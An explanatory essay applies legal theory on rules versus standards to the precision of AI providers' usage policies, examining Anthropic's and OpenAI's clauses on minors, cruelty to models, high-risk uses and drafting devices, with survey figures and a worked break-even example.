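# How precise AI usage policies should be, and how precision affects compliance

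## Usage policies, rules and standards

A usage policy is a provider's published, binding statement of what people may not do with its AI products. The provider is the company that offers the model and enforces the policy, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many companies call the document an acceptable use policy. Most of it is a list of forbidden uses, such as writing malware or harassing someone. The provider also states what it may do to people who break the policy, such as limiting their queries or closing their accounts. Some clauses are exact enough for anyone to check, while others require the provider to judge a use after it has happened. How exact the clauses should be, and whether exactness makes people more likely to comply, is an old problem in law that AI providers now face too.

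*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) recounts that websites, employers, schools and public libraries had usage policies long before generative AI. Some libraries with 3D printers, for example, forbid patrons to print untraceable guns. AI providers bind their users through a contract or a licence. Companies that run a model on their own computers usually put the policy in the terms that every user accepts, while those that publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have to attach their conditions to the download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) shows that companies do this differently. Meta includes its policy in the Llama 4 licence, and a violation can end the licence. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and has a separate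 usage policy that the models' own documentation never mentions. Klyman doubts that such licences are enforceable, because courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover models, and developers can't see what people do on their own machines. He still expects companies to comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk.

### The documents around it

Terms of service are the wider contract and cover more than misuse. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, include a promise to protect API customers (developers who reach the model through a programming interface) against certain intellectual property claims, and say which document prevails in a conflict. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the index of its legal documents, lists the usage policies under a separate heading. Whether a policy is part of the contract depends on whether the terms refer to it as such. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort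 and colleagues, 2026) used that test to annotate the consumer terms of six AI services. Under these terms, a user can break a usage policy with text the model wrote. The paper found that providers made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's norms, while giving them no control over how the model works.

Large customers often negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) stated that customers' existing agreements still applied, along with any express permissions in them. The public text may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular customer is allowed to do. Klyman worries that the provider and its client know the real limits, while regulators and the public know only the published ones.

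Other documents, which Klyman calls model behaviour policies, cover how the model itself should behave. A provider implements one by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by adding a classifier, an automated system that judges whether a use breaks the policy. These limits overlap with those in usage policies but are not identical. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly warns that a user who is blocked has not necessarily violated anything. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model, also list unsuitable uses, but they are not contracts and are not binding.

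Providers also have enforcement guidelines, which are more detailed instructions that they give to their reviewers and build into their classifiers. They often don't publish these guidelines. A clause that is vague to the public can therefore be quite exact to the person applying it, so it is risky to judge a provider's precision from its published policy alone.

### Four kinds of reader

Most ordinary users do not read usage policies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) treats this as well established and assumes that users don't read updates either. For these users, a useful policy is short and plainly worded, with limits close to what a sensible person would guess.

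Developers who build products on a model need to know whether a use is allowed before they spend money on it. They want definitions, thresholds and lists of what falls outside a clause, and will accept a longer policy to get them. They may also have to comply with several providers' policies at once. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven companies, and Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the restrictions he tracked. Academic researchers have some of the same needs but less legal help. Davidson and colleagues describe them as having to guess at what the terms leave out and hope that the company reads them the same way.

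A human reviewer applying the policy to a suspicious conversation needs criteria on which two colleagues would agree, and those criteria must depend on facts the reviewer can find. Finding the facts is harder for a classifier, which usually has little beyond the conversation to go on. For example, Anthropic forbids people to look for weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". The wording is clear enough to a security professional who holds a signed letter from the owner, but the conversation may not show that the letter exists.

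The wording of a usage policy also affects how the model is tested. Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, in which the company counts a refusal as mistaken when the model wrongly treats a harmless request as a breach of the usage policy. If the policy is unclear about what is harmless, it is also unclear which refusals the test should count as mistaken.

### Rules, standards and precision

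Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is mostly fixed before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is mostly settled afterwards, case by case. Anthropic uses both. Its section on children's safety sets a rule by defining a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction". Its ban on "sustained and needless" abusive or cruel behavior toward its models is a standard. The text doesn't specify how many messages make cruelty sustained, or whether a novelist testing a villain's dialogue needs it, so Anthropic will have to decide when such a case comes up.

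A policy is precise to the extent that its text alone settles whether a given act is allowed. Precision is easy to confuse with brevity. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "real money gambling", but a reader cannot tell from those three words whether a program that calculates poker odds is forbidden. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, once had a much longer and clumsier but far more precise clause, which banned automatically posting its model's output to any public website where more than 100 people might see it.

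### Three kinds of discretion

Discretion is the provider's freedom to interpret a clause, to decide whether to enforce it, and to grant exceptions. Precise drafting reduces only the freedom to interpret.

A precise rule does not by itself commit a company to enforcing it. Anthropic's age limit, "under 18", is clear, but when Anthropic suspects a violation of its policy, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access, so it can also do nothing. Anthropic does commit itself on child sexual abuse material, which it says it "will report" to the authorities, though it keeps its discretion almost everywhere else. That commitment comes from using "will" instead of "may", since the definition of a minor stays the same.

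Companies can also make exceptions however the rules are worded. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adjust the restrictions if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant exceptions to chosen partners case by case. It may also withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, which seems to let it act against someone who has broken none of the listed rules.

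A vague rule can also leave the provider with little discretion. Suppose a provider promised to suspend every account that an outside panel found guilty of needless cruelty. The clause would still be vague, but the provider would have almost no discretion, because the panel would decide what counts as needless cruelty.

A person who objects to a provider's discretion needs to specify whether they mean discretion in interpreting rules or in enforcing them. A more precise definition of cruelty would not help a user who complains that the provider banned her for something it let a large customer do. Regulations also differ in whether they require enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman points out that it does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023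 measures on generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, through warnings, reduced functions or suspension.

### Diver's three tests

A good clause needs more than precision. The most useful account of what else matters comes from administrative law, where public agencies had been arguing about vague and rigid regulations for decades. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, generally favored precision. Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University, wrote a report for the Conference and developed it into an article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). The article examines how much precision is enough, and begins by dividing precision into three qualities.

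A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without excessive difficulty or effort. And it is congruent if it produces the behavior that the drafter wanted. Failures of congruence go two ways: an over-inclusive clause catches harmless acts that it was not meant for, and an under-inclusive one misses harmful acts that it was meant for. (Diver uses "rule" loosely, for any wording in which an agency expresses its policy, so his tests cover standards too.)

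Diver uses the example of retiring airline pilots. The drafter wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver tries three wordings.

| Wording | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after a sixtieth birthday | Yes | Yes, almost mechanical | Poorly: it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying |
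| Nobody may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident | No, readings vary widely | Easy to remember, but the single judgment may conceal many inquiries | Apparently, if readers take "unreasonable" as the drafter did |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables | Yes | No | Possibly very well |

The qualities conflict because the aim depends on many facts about each pilot. A drafter can use one fact, such as age, as a stand-in and accept the resulting mistakes. The drafter can instead list all the facts, but that makes the text hard to use. The remaining choice is to name the aim with a word like "unreasonable" and let each reader weigh the facts, but then readers disagree.

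Diver considers two kinds of revision, and neither solves the problem. An exception for robust sixty-year-olds would require a definition of "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while the ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying. The drafter could instead keep the "unreasonable risk" standard and list age, physical condition, alertness and skill as factors to consider. That helps less than it seems to, because the list doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. Usage policies contain many lists like this, and they have the same problem.

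Anthropic's clauses get mixed results on the tests. An age limit of 18 is transparent, but it is accessible only to reviewers who know the person's age, and they often don't when looking at a picture or a piece of fiction. The ban on needless cruelty probably follows its purpose more closely than any rule based on counting hostile messages could, but two honest reviewers could still disagree about most of the hard cases.

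Diver also warns against judging a clause by its wording alone. If pilots and airlines had all come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "over 60", the vague wording would be as transparent as the exact one. He outlines an experiment in which a sample of the intended readers apply the rule to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another measures transparency, their agreement with the drafter's intended answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver thought these measures were expensive and only rough substitutes for the qualities themselves. They look more practical for an AI provider, which already employs people to decide such cases and could give the same cases to a classifier. Even with good measurements, the drafter would still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

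### What the surveys counted

Klyman's survey is the broadest count of what usage policies contain, but it is now out of date, since he last updated the list of policies in April 2024. He read the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had the most, with 69. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, weapons in 7, and eating disorders in 4.

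Klyman recorded a restriction only where a policy used nearly identical language, and all 30 developers also had a general ban on unlawful content, so a missing weapons clause did not amount to permission. A long list of restrictions also does not prove that a developer is strict. Developers who published their model weights often could not enforce their restrictions, yet they averaged 24.5, compared with 20 for those who did not publish them. One explanation Klyman offers is that a prohibition is easier to add when nobody will have to act on it.

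In a smaller comparison, Davidson and colleagues checked terms they had collected from five providers in November 2025 against 15 broad categories. Anthropic covered all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7. Such counts are of limited use, because the researchers found only a few specific clauses under many of Google's headings. Neither survey measured precision in the sense used here, which is different from coverage.

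AI companies disclosed much less about how they enforced their usage policies than about what they prohibited. Klyman's April 2024 post of the same title drew on the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring study in which researchers score AI companies on what they disclose. All 10 companies in it published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and two gave users any justification when enforcing it.

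*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 69% on usage policies, against roughly 41% on the index as a whole. Anthropic scored 100% on usage policies and Meta 40%. The average is this high partly because every company earned the points for two of the category's five questions, on disclosing who may use the model and for what. On the other three, which cover the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and differences between regions, the companies together earned a little under half of the available points, and Meta earned none. The 2025 edition also dropped the earlier questions about justification and appeals, so it doesn't update the two-in-ten figure.

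Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organizations, reaches a similar conclusion. It rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading organizations and limited among the rest. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, but the public still does not know how common the other forms of misuse are.

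## Choosing between a rule and a standard for a clause

A drafter may know what conduct to forbid but not how precisely to define it in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic treatment of that choice, compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an "excessive speed". The two bans can have the same aim, but their costs differ.

### What each form costs

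A legislature ought to study roads, cars and accidents before it sets a speed limit of 55, but it can ban "excessive" speed with almost no preparation. Drivers can read 55 off a sign, but to obey a ban on "excessive" speed they have to predict what a court will decide later. When the police catch a driver, the court has to establish how fast the car was going, and under the ban it also has to decide what speed was acceptable on that road in that weather.

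A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work each time someone consults or applies it. The legislature does its research once, so a rule becomes more worthwhile as cases accumulate, provided they resemble one another. Accidents are common, but they happen in so many ways that a lawmaker who tried to prescribe the right precaution for each would spend most of the effort on situations that never arise. That is a good reason for negligence law to require only reasonable care.

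Kaplow also expected that if people can find out how a rule applies to them more easily than how a standard does, they are more likely to follow the rule. For usage policies, this matters mostly for developers, since few ordinary users open the policy.

The work is also split between the provider, which drafts and enforces the clause, and its users, who have to work out what it means. If 1,000 developers each spend two hours trying to understand a vague clause, they lose 2,000 hours, none of which appears in the provider's budget. A provider that counts only its own time will therefore choose standards too often.

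Kaplow's comparison also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. A customer usually knows its own cost much better than the provider does. Under a standard, the customer has a reason to exaggerate that cost when arguing that its use of the AI was reasonable.

### Over- and under-inclusion

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, 1974) listed many of these costs earlier. It argued that precise rules make penalties more predictable, which deters offenders and reassures people whose conduct is harmless. Precise rules also make disputes cheaper to settle, because both sides can see who would win. The paper weighed these benefits against the harm from a rule's mistakes. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, and language is too imprecise to fully describe the ones they do foresee, so a precise rule will be over-inclusive in some cases and under-inclusive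 in others.

Suppose a provider banned all code that exploits a software flaw. The clause would stop a company from testing its own servers with such code. It would still let a thief use the model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

Kaplow thought people often made this comparison unfairly, by choosing a simple rule and a sophisticated standard. A rule can be as detailed as its drafter wants, as Diver's tables for pilots show. A standard can also be crude in practice, since a court in a hurry may look at only one or two of the facts that matter. How complicated a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions, and Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), covers them in different parts.

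Kaplow is right about the logic, but in practice rules do tend to be cruder than standards, because detailed rules are so hard for people to use. Before rejecting a rule as too crude, a provider should still ask how much work a more detailed one would take. It should also ask how many facts its reviewers will really weigh under the standard, given the few minutes they have for each case.

### An invented example

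In this invented example, a provider is choosing between a rule and a standard for a clause. The rule takes 400 hours to write and the standard takes 40. Clear cases take equally long to review under both, so only borderline cases affect the difference in review time. A reviewer spends 3 minutes on a borderline case under the rule and 15 minutes under the standard.

The rule takes 360 hours longer to write than the standard but saves 12 minutes on each borderline case, so it makes up the extra time after 1,800 such cases. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 6% of borderline cases and the standard in 4%. If each error takes up an hour of the provider's time, perhaps in handling the complaint, the rule's extra errors add an average of 1.2 minutes per borderline case, which reduces the saving to 10.8 minutes.

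| What the provider counts | Net saving per borderline case under the rule | Borderline cases before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time only | 12 minutes | 1,800 |
| Time, plus errors costing 1 hour each | 10.8 minutes | 2,000 |
| Time, plus errors costing 5 hours each | 6 minutes | 3,600 |
| Time, plus errors costing 10 hours each | None | Never |

In general, the break-even number is the extra writing cost divided by the net saving per case:

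N = (W_rule − W_standard) / [(t_standard − t_rule) − c × (e_rule − e_standard)]

Here W is the time to write the clause, t the time per borderline case, e the error rate and c the cost of an error. When the denominator is zero or less, the benefit never makes up for the time spent writing the clause, however many cases arise.

High stakes favor whichever form produces fewer mistakes, and that isn't always a standard. If reviewers disagree so much about a standard that they decide 6% of cases wrongly, compared with 4% under a rule, and each error counts as ten hours, the rule becomes the better choice after 900 cases. Using one figure for all errors also hides a choice about how to weigh them, since wrongly suspending a customer is much less serious than missing a weapons plot.

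Large providers can reach numbers like these quickly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. If one in 725 of those bans had involved a borderline case under a single clause, that clause would have had 2,000 such cases in six months. But the total also includes bans for breaching the terms of service and the regional restrictions, and it does not show how many cases were borderline. A clause on a common kind of misuse probably passes the break-even point easily, while a clause on something rare may never reach it.

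### Fairness and autonomy

Lawyers have also debated rules and standards in terms of how people in power should treat others. This applies to suspensions, because people object to an unfair suspension mainly for how it treats the user, rather than for the reviewers' time it wasted.

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) illustrates the choice between a rule and a standard with the age at which people can make binding contracts, traditionally 21. The age limit is meant to protect people who are too immature to choose freely, but it shuts out some mature twenty-year-olds and fails to protect some immature adults. Without it, an official would have to assess each person's maturity, and might do so arbitrarily or with prejudice.

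Kennedy argued more broadly that disputes about the form of law and disputes about its substance are one conflict, which he traced through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument. In his account, people who favor rules tend to be individualists, who think people should be free to pursue their own interests up to a known line and should bear the results of their own mistakes. People who favor standards tend to think we owe one another some consideration even where no rule forbids selfishness, and that a court may ask whether someone behaved decently.

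In *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), a study of the US Supreme Court, Kathleen Sullivan doubted that either rules or standards belong to one political side. She showed that both can be defended as fair. A rule treats everyone who shares the named fact the same way and leaves officials less room for favoritism. A standard lets officials treat people alike when their situations really are alike, which spares those whom the rule fits badly. She added that rules can also be defended on grounds of liberty, since people can plan their lives when they know where official power stops. Her further arguments for standards were that they protect people less skilled at exploiting gaps and make the decision-maker weigh the competing interests openly.

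These arguments apply unevenly to AI providers. The argument that rules restrain power is stronger than in ordinary law, because a provider writes the policy, enforces it and hears the appeals, whereas a court that applies a standard is usually separate from the legislature that wrote it. The argument that standards encourage open deliberation is weaker, because a provider can suspend an account without explaining its decision, so the user faces the unpredictability of a standard without seeing the reasoning that was supposed to justify it.

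### Anyone under 18

Weighing the work of writing a rule against the work it saves later supports Anthropic's age limit of 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". The limit has to work for a very large number of cases that are alike in the relevant way. It was also easy to write, because 18 is already the usual legal threshold. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also uses 18, but makes an exception where national law sets an earlier age of majority. Anthropic's wording removes that exception, so a reviewer doesn't have to find out where the user lives or what the local law is.

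An over-inclusive definition is also far less harmful here than an under-inclusive one. In a country where people come of age at 16, the definition treats some legal adults as children, but this does them little harm, since few people have a legitimate need for sexualized material about a seventeen-year-old. It therefore makes sense to accept a good deal of over-inclusion in exchange for certainty.

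The age line also decides fewer cases than it appears to. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content about adults as well, so explicit material breaks the policy whether its subject is 17 or 18. The subject's age does affect whether Anthropic's promise to alert the authorities applies. The section on children also contains many standards alongside its definition of a minor, so a reviewer who knows that a character is 15 still has to judge whether a story "sexualizes" her.

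### Cruelty to models

Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" took effect on November 12, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that the ban would apply only in extreme cases, where people are cruel repeatedly and "with no discernible purpose". Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reported that Anthropic excluded ordinary frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, and the testing and study of models. Swearing at Claude over broken code or writing a torture scene therefore doesn't break the rule.

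These exclusions appear in Anthropic's announcement of the changes but not in the clause itself, so a user who reads only the policy will not know about them. They also leave much to judgment, since people can disagree about what counts as a "common" version of frustration.

Anthropic's main sanction on Claude.ai and Claude Code, its chat and programming products, is to let Claude end the conversation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). This is mild, since the user can then start another. Anthropic first gave this ability to two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in August 2025. It described ending a chat as a last resort after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user, and ruled it out where someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic predicted that the vast majority of users would never see this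 happen, but Goa notes that it has published no figures to check the prediction against.

The clause's new wording does not mention banning anyone, as Sood (2026) observed in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, but the policy's general sanctions apply to every clause, so Anthropic could still close an account for cruelty to Claude. The clause also applies to people who use Claude through other companies' products, where Anthropic has not named ending the conversation as its main response.

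A standard suits this clause better than a rule. If Anthropic is right about how rare the conduct is, the company may never see 2,000 borderline cases, and the ones it does see will have little in common. A rule would need something countable, such as 20 hostile messages in a row. That would catch a screenwriter revising an argument between two characters and miss someone who put all the cruelty into one elaborate message. Errors also do little harm as long as the usual consequence is having to open a new chat. If Anthropic began to suspend accounts, errors would do more harm, and the company would owe users a more definite text.

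A more serious weakness is that Anthropic is unsure what the clause is for. Reviewers use a standard's purpose to decide what it covers, and EconoTimes reports that the company regards the moral status of its models as uncertain. If the aim is to protect a being that might suffer, abuse from an unattended script should matter as much as abuse from a person. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm whom Goa quotes, offered a different justification, that these systems reflect what people put into them. A reviewer who took that view might care much less about the script. The word "needless" does not settle the matter, because it concerns the user's reasons for being cruel, not who or what the cruelty harms.

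### Rules that age

Kaplow's advantage for rules depends on their lasting long enough to make up for the work of drafting them. Ehrlich and Posner had already listed obsolescence as a drawback of precision, since a rule names particular circumstances and those circumstances change. In the invented example, a rule has to settle 2,000 borderline cases to make up for its drafting, which takes two years for a clause with 1,000 cases a year. If the provider has to rewrite the rule from scratch after one year, it never reaches that point. A clause with 10,000 cases a year reaches it in about ten weeks, so its drafter can worry much less about the rule becoming outdated.

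Yearly revision is a realistic assumption. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company revises its policy each year as its models' abilities change and customers respond. The versions it has replaced include those that took effect in September 2023 and June 2024. A revision need not change every clause, and the update describes most of its changes as clarifications. Anthropic added examples to show how the existing rules applied to the longer and more independent work Claude had begun to do.

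The changes on deception illustrate this. Anthropic had caught state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy's existing wording was evidently broad enough to prohibit this, but readers had to piece the prohibition together from the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic gathered the rules into one section.

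Another new clause forbids planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on. Such a precise ban would have made little sense before people began asking chatbots for answers. A general ban on deceiving audiences about where content comes from could have covered the same conduct from the start, though marketers might reasonably have been unsure whether it did.

Blunt rules can also forbid too much. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same revision dropped a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra requirements such as review by a qualified person. A standard could have let reviewers allow harmless targeting without waiting for the policy to be revised.

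A rule that depends on what models can do, or on how people currently use them, goes out of date much faster than one that depends on a fact about people. Anthropic has no reason to change its definition of a minor, for example, when models become more capable. Careful wording can make a rule last longer. Anthropic's new requirements for AI that controls machinery apply to lasers "above eye- and skin-safe levels" and leave the exact level to specialists in laser safety, who can revise it without Anthropic's help.

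Standards don't stay open-ended forever either. After the US Supreme Court adopts a standard, lower courts often develop smaller rules to make it easier to apply, which Michael Coenen calls rulification in *Rules Against Rulification* (2014). In several areas of law, the Supreme Court has told them to stop and apply the standard in its pure form. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), for instance, it rejected a checklist that Florida's highest court had required for deciding whether a drug-sniffing dog was reliable.

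Something similar is bound to happen inside an AI company. Reviewers who have seen the same problem 500 times will want a shortcut, and their manager will put one into the enforcement guidelines. A provider that saved 360 hours by publishing a standard may then spend those hours on the guidelines. It can at least revise a guideline overnight, whereas a change to the public policy would take weeks of notice (five, in this case, for Anthropic's users). But a guideline can go out of date just as a published rule can, and users can't see when it has.

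### When machines apply the standard

Kaplow compared the costs of human work. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that technology would change those costs so much that lawmakers would no longer have to choose between rules and standards. A lawmaker would state a goal, much like a standard, and machines would translate it into an enormous catalog of simple, rule-like commands covering every possible situation, which the paper calls micro-directives. A driver would see the right speed for that car on that road in that weather, instead of a fixed limit or a ban on excessive speed.

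Language models already do part of this for usage policies. They can apply a standard to a conversation as it happens and refuse a request before anyone is harmed. If a model in the invented example prepared each borderline case so well that a reviewer needed 4 minutes under the standard instead of 15, the rule, at 3 minutes, would save only one minute per case. Its extra errors, at an hour each, would still add an average of 1.2 minutes per case, so the rule would never save time overall, however many cases there were.

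Models can also reduce the time it takes to write rules. A drafter could use one to test a proposed wording on thousands of old cases and find the mistakes before publishing it. Suppose this cut writing time to a quarter, to 100 hours for a rule and 10 for a standard, while review times stayed at 3 and 15 minutes per case. The rule would then save time overall after about 500 cases instead of about 2,000. Whether models make rules or standards more attractive depends on whether they speed up writing or review more. Most of the work of using a standard has always been in applying it, so faster judgment probably helps standards more, provided that the model treats similar cases alike.

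The choice may not disappear altogether. Casey and Niblett assume that the lawmaker has a goal for the machines to translate, but legislatures often pass vague laws because their members disagree about the goal, and Anthropic's clause on cruelty shows that a company can be unsure of its own. A model could still sort conversations into cruel and harmless ones, but its classifications would then determine the clause's purpose case by case.

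Dan Burk raised a different worry, about copyright, in *Algorithmic Fair Use* (2019). American law allows some copying as "fair use", which courts assess by weighing several factors. Burk argued that if platforms built software to make that assessment, people would get used to the software's version of fairness, and the legal standard would gradually shift to match. A usage policy is at least as exposed to this shift, because no outside court regularly decides cases under it. If a classifier starts flagging all dark fiction, writers may stop submitting it, and the provider will get few of the complaints that might have revealed the mistake.

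A person judged by a machine may also want a reason she can dispute. This objection was stronger in 2017, when predictive systems typically produced a score. A language model can write a paragraph about why a conversation looked cruel. The paragraph may not describe what led to the verdict, but it gives the user something to answer.

Finally, using AI to judge cases mostly helps the provider. In Casey and Niblett's scheme, the driver knows the right speed before setting off and can rely on it. A developer can ask Claude whether a planned product would break the usage policy, but Anthropic does not promise in that policy to honor the model's answer. Until a provider makes such a promise, AI will make its standards easier to enforce, but developers will still have to guess whether their products comply.

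## Drafting the clause

The wording of a provider's clauses largely determines how much a developer has to guess. Providers rely on a few drafting techniques, each of which leaves some cases undecided. The examples in the table come from the Anthropic and OpenAI policies in force at the end of November 2026.

### Seven drafting devices

| Device | Example | Effect on precision | Who bears the remaining doubt |
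|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | OpenAI: "academic dishonesty" | Settles the obvious cases and gives no help with the rest | The user |
| Open list | Anthropic: "This includes using our products or services to" | Settles the listed acts, but an unlisted act may still fall under the heading | The user |
| Closed list | Anthropic: "any of the following, which are 'High-risk Areas'" | Puts everything off the list outside the clause | The provider, if it forgot something |
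| Defined term | Anthropic: "someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output" | Replaces a broad question with a narrower one | Whoever has to apply the definition |
| Stated exclusion | Anthropic: "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" | Settles a group of cases in the user's favor | The provider, if the exclusion is too generous |
| Purpose condition | Anthropic: "with the intent of causing emotional harm" | Narrows the clause, but makes it depend on a fact that is hard to see | The provider, at least on paper |
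| Catch-all | Anthropic: "Violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" | Makes the clause as precise as the law it refers to | The user |

A prohibition without definitions works well when everyone already agrees on what its words mean. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty without defining the term, and universities' rules on it differ. A student who asks ChatGPT to correct her grammar may be cheating at one college and not at another, so she has to find out which rules apply to her.

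Most of Anthropic's bans consist of a heading and a non-exhaustive list of examples. The examples show what kind of conduct the heading covers, and a reviewer can cite one when suspending an account. But a developer can't confirm that a product is allowed by checking it against them. The examples under Anthropic's heading on predatory practices, for instance, include pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. A company that wants to use Claude to sell extended warranties to retired people won't find warranties there, but it can infer very little from that about whether its product is allowed.

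A closed list covers only the uses it names. Anthropic uses one for the "high-risk areas" in which a qualified person has to review the model's recommendations. The risk is that the drafter left something out. Losing a checking account can hurt as much as failing to get a loan, but a bank that let Claude decide whose account to close would have trouble finding that use among the eleven areas.

Exclusions are the most useful device for developers, provided they actually exclude something. Anthropic's section on hacking has a good one, which permits security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorization to test. The exclusion in its surveillance section is badly drafted. That section "does not prohibit" journalism, content moderation and several other activities, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above", which include tracking a person's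 movements without consent. A reporter who uses flight records to follow an arms dealer is doing journalism but also tracking someone without consent, so the exclusion doesn't change whether her work is allowed.

Readers may also take an exclusion to be wider than it is. In Germany, Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) advised product teams that a feature for analyzing individual employees' messages needs either consent or another sound legal basis, but Anthropic's text mentions only consent. European employers often prefer other legal grounds because an employee may not feel free to refuse consent. An employer could therefore follow this advice, comply with data protection law and still break the usage policy.

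A purpose condition exempts people who do an ordinary thing for an ordinary reason. Anthropic forbids users to identify people from anonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", so a woman may look for the stranger who once helped her on a forum. The wording implies that the provider has to establish the user's purpose, but in practice this depends on the policy's enforcement paragraph, which Rijo compared with the previous version. In 2025 Anthropic could act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, whereas now a suspicion is enough. The new paragraph also adds a warning to the list of sanctions, which makes acting on a suspicion less harsh. Even so, a user whose purpose is unclear has less protection than the clause suggests.

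Anthropic's clause on agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks through browsers and other tools, has no purpose condition. Whoever builds or runs an agent is responsible for what it does, and Cornelißen concludes that "the agent did it on its own" is no defense. The clause is precise about who is to blame, though the developer may have been unable to foresee the act.

With a catch-all clause, the drafter doesn't have to foresee every case. Anthropic's catch-all refers to the law, so users can look up whether a use is allowed or pay someone to do it, while OpenAI's general right to withhold access gives them nothing to look up.

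### Three versions of the high-risk requirements

Anthropic permits some risky uses of AI on conditions because they are too valuable to ban. It first set these uses apart in 2024, when it identified some "high-risk use cases" and gave them additional requirements, according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*. The same revision required organizations to help their users understand that they were dealing with an AI system.

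In 2025 Anthropic limited the requirements to "specific consumer-facing use cases", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* described this as a clarification that duties such as human oversight applied only to consumer-facing outputs. The revision added one adjective, which must have reassured many firms that sell software to other businesses.

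It also made the policy harder to apply in some of the cases that matter most. Suppose an insurer uses Claude to decide claims, and only the insurer's staff see what Claude writes. The requirements cover this use if "consumer-facing" depends on who the decision affects, but not if it depends on who reads the output. Neowin's phrase, "consumer-facing outputs", fits the second reading better. Under that reading, a chatbot that openly advised a customer would have needed a human reviewer, but a system that rejected her claim without showing her its output would not. This seems backwards, because the customer can at least question a chatbot's advice.

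The November 2026 text drops the adjective. The requirements now apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation", and Anthropic has replaced what Rijo calls seven broad categories with eleven areas:

- legal advice, medical advice and personal finance
- credit, insurance and housing
- employment, and education and credentials
- access to healthcare, and public benefits and services
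- legal status and the outcome of disputes

Anthropic's revision added precision by listing the acts that count under each area. Employment includes ranking and rejecting candidates, as well as "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay". The maker of a scheduling app for restaurants might never have thought of its product as high-risk, but can now quickly find out that it may be.

According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's position is that the duties have not changed and the policy now specifies when they apply. That is fair for the main duties, since a qualified person must still review the recommendation and the people affected must still learn that AI was involved. But developers mostly need to know when a duty applies. An insurer that read "consumer-facing" narrowly in 2025 now has two duties it thought it could ignore.

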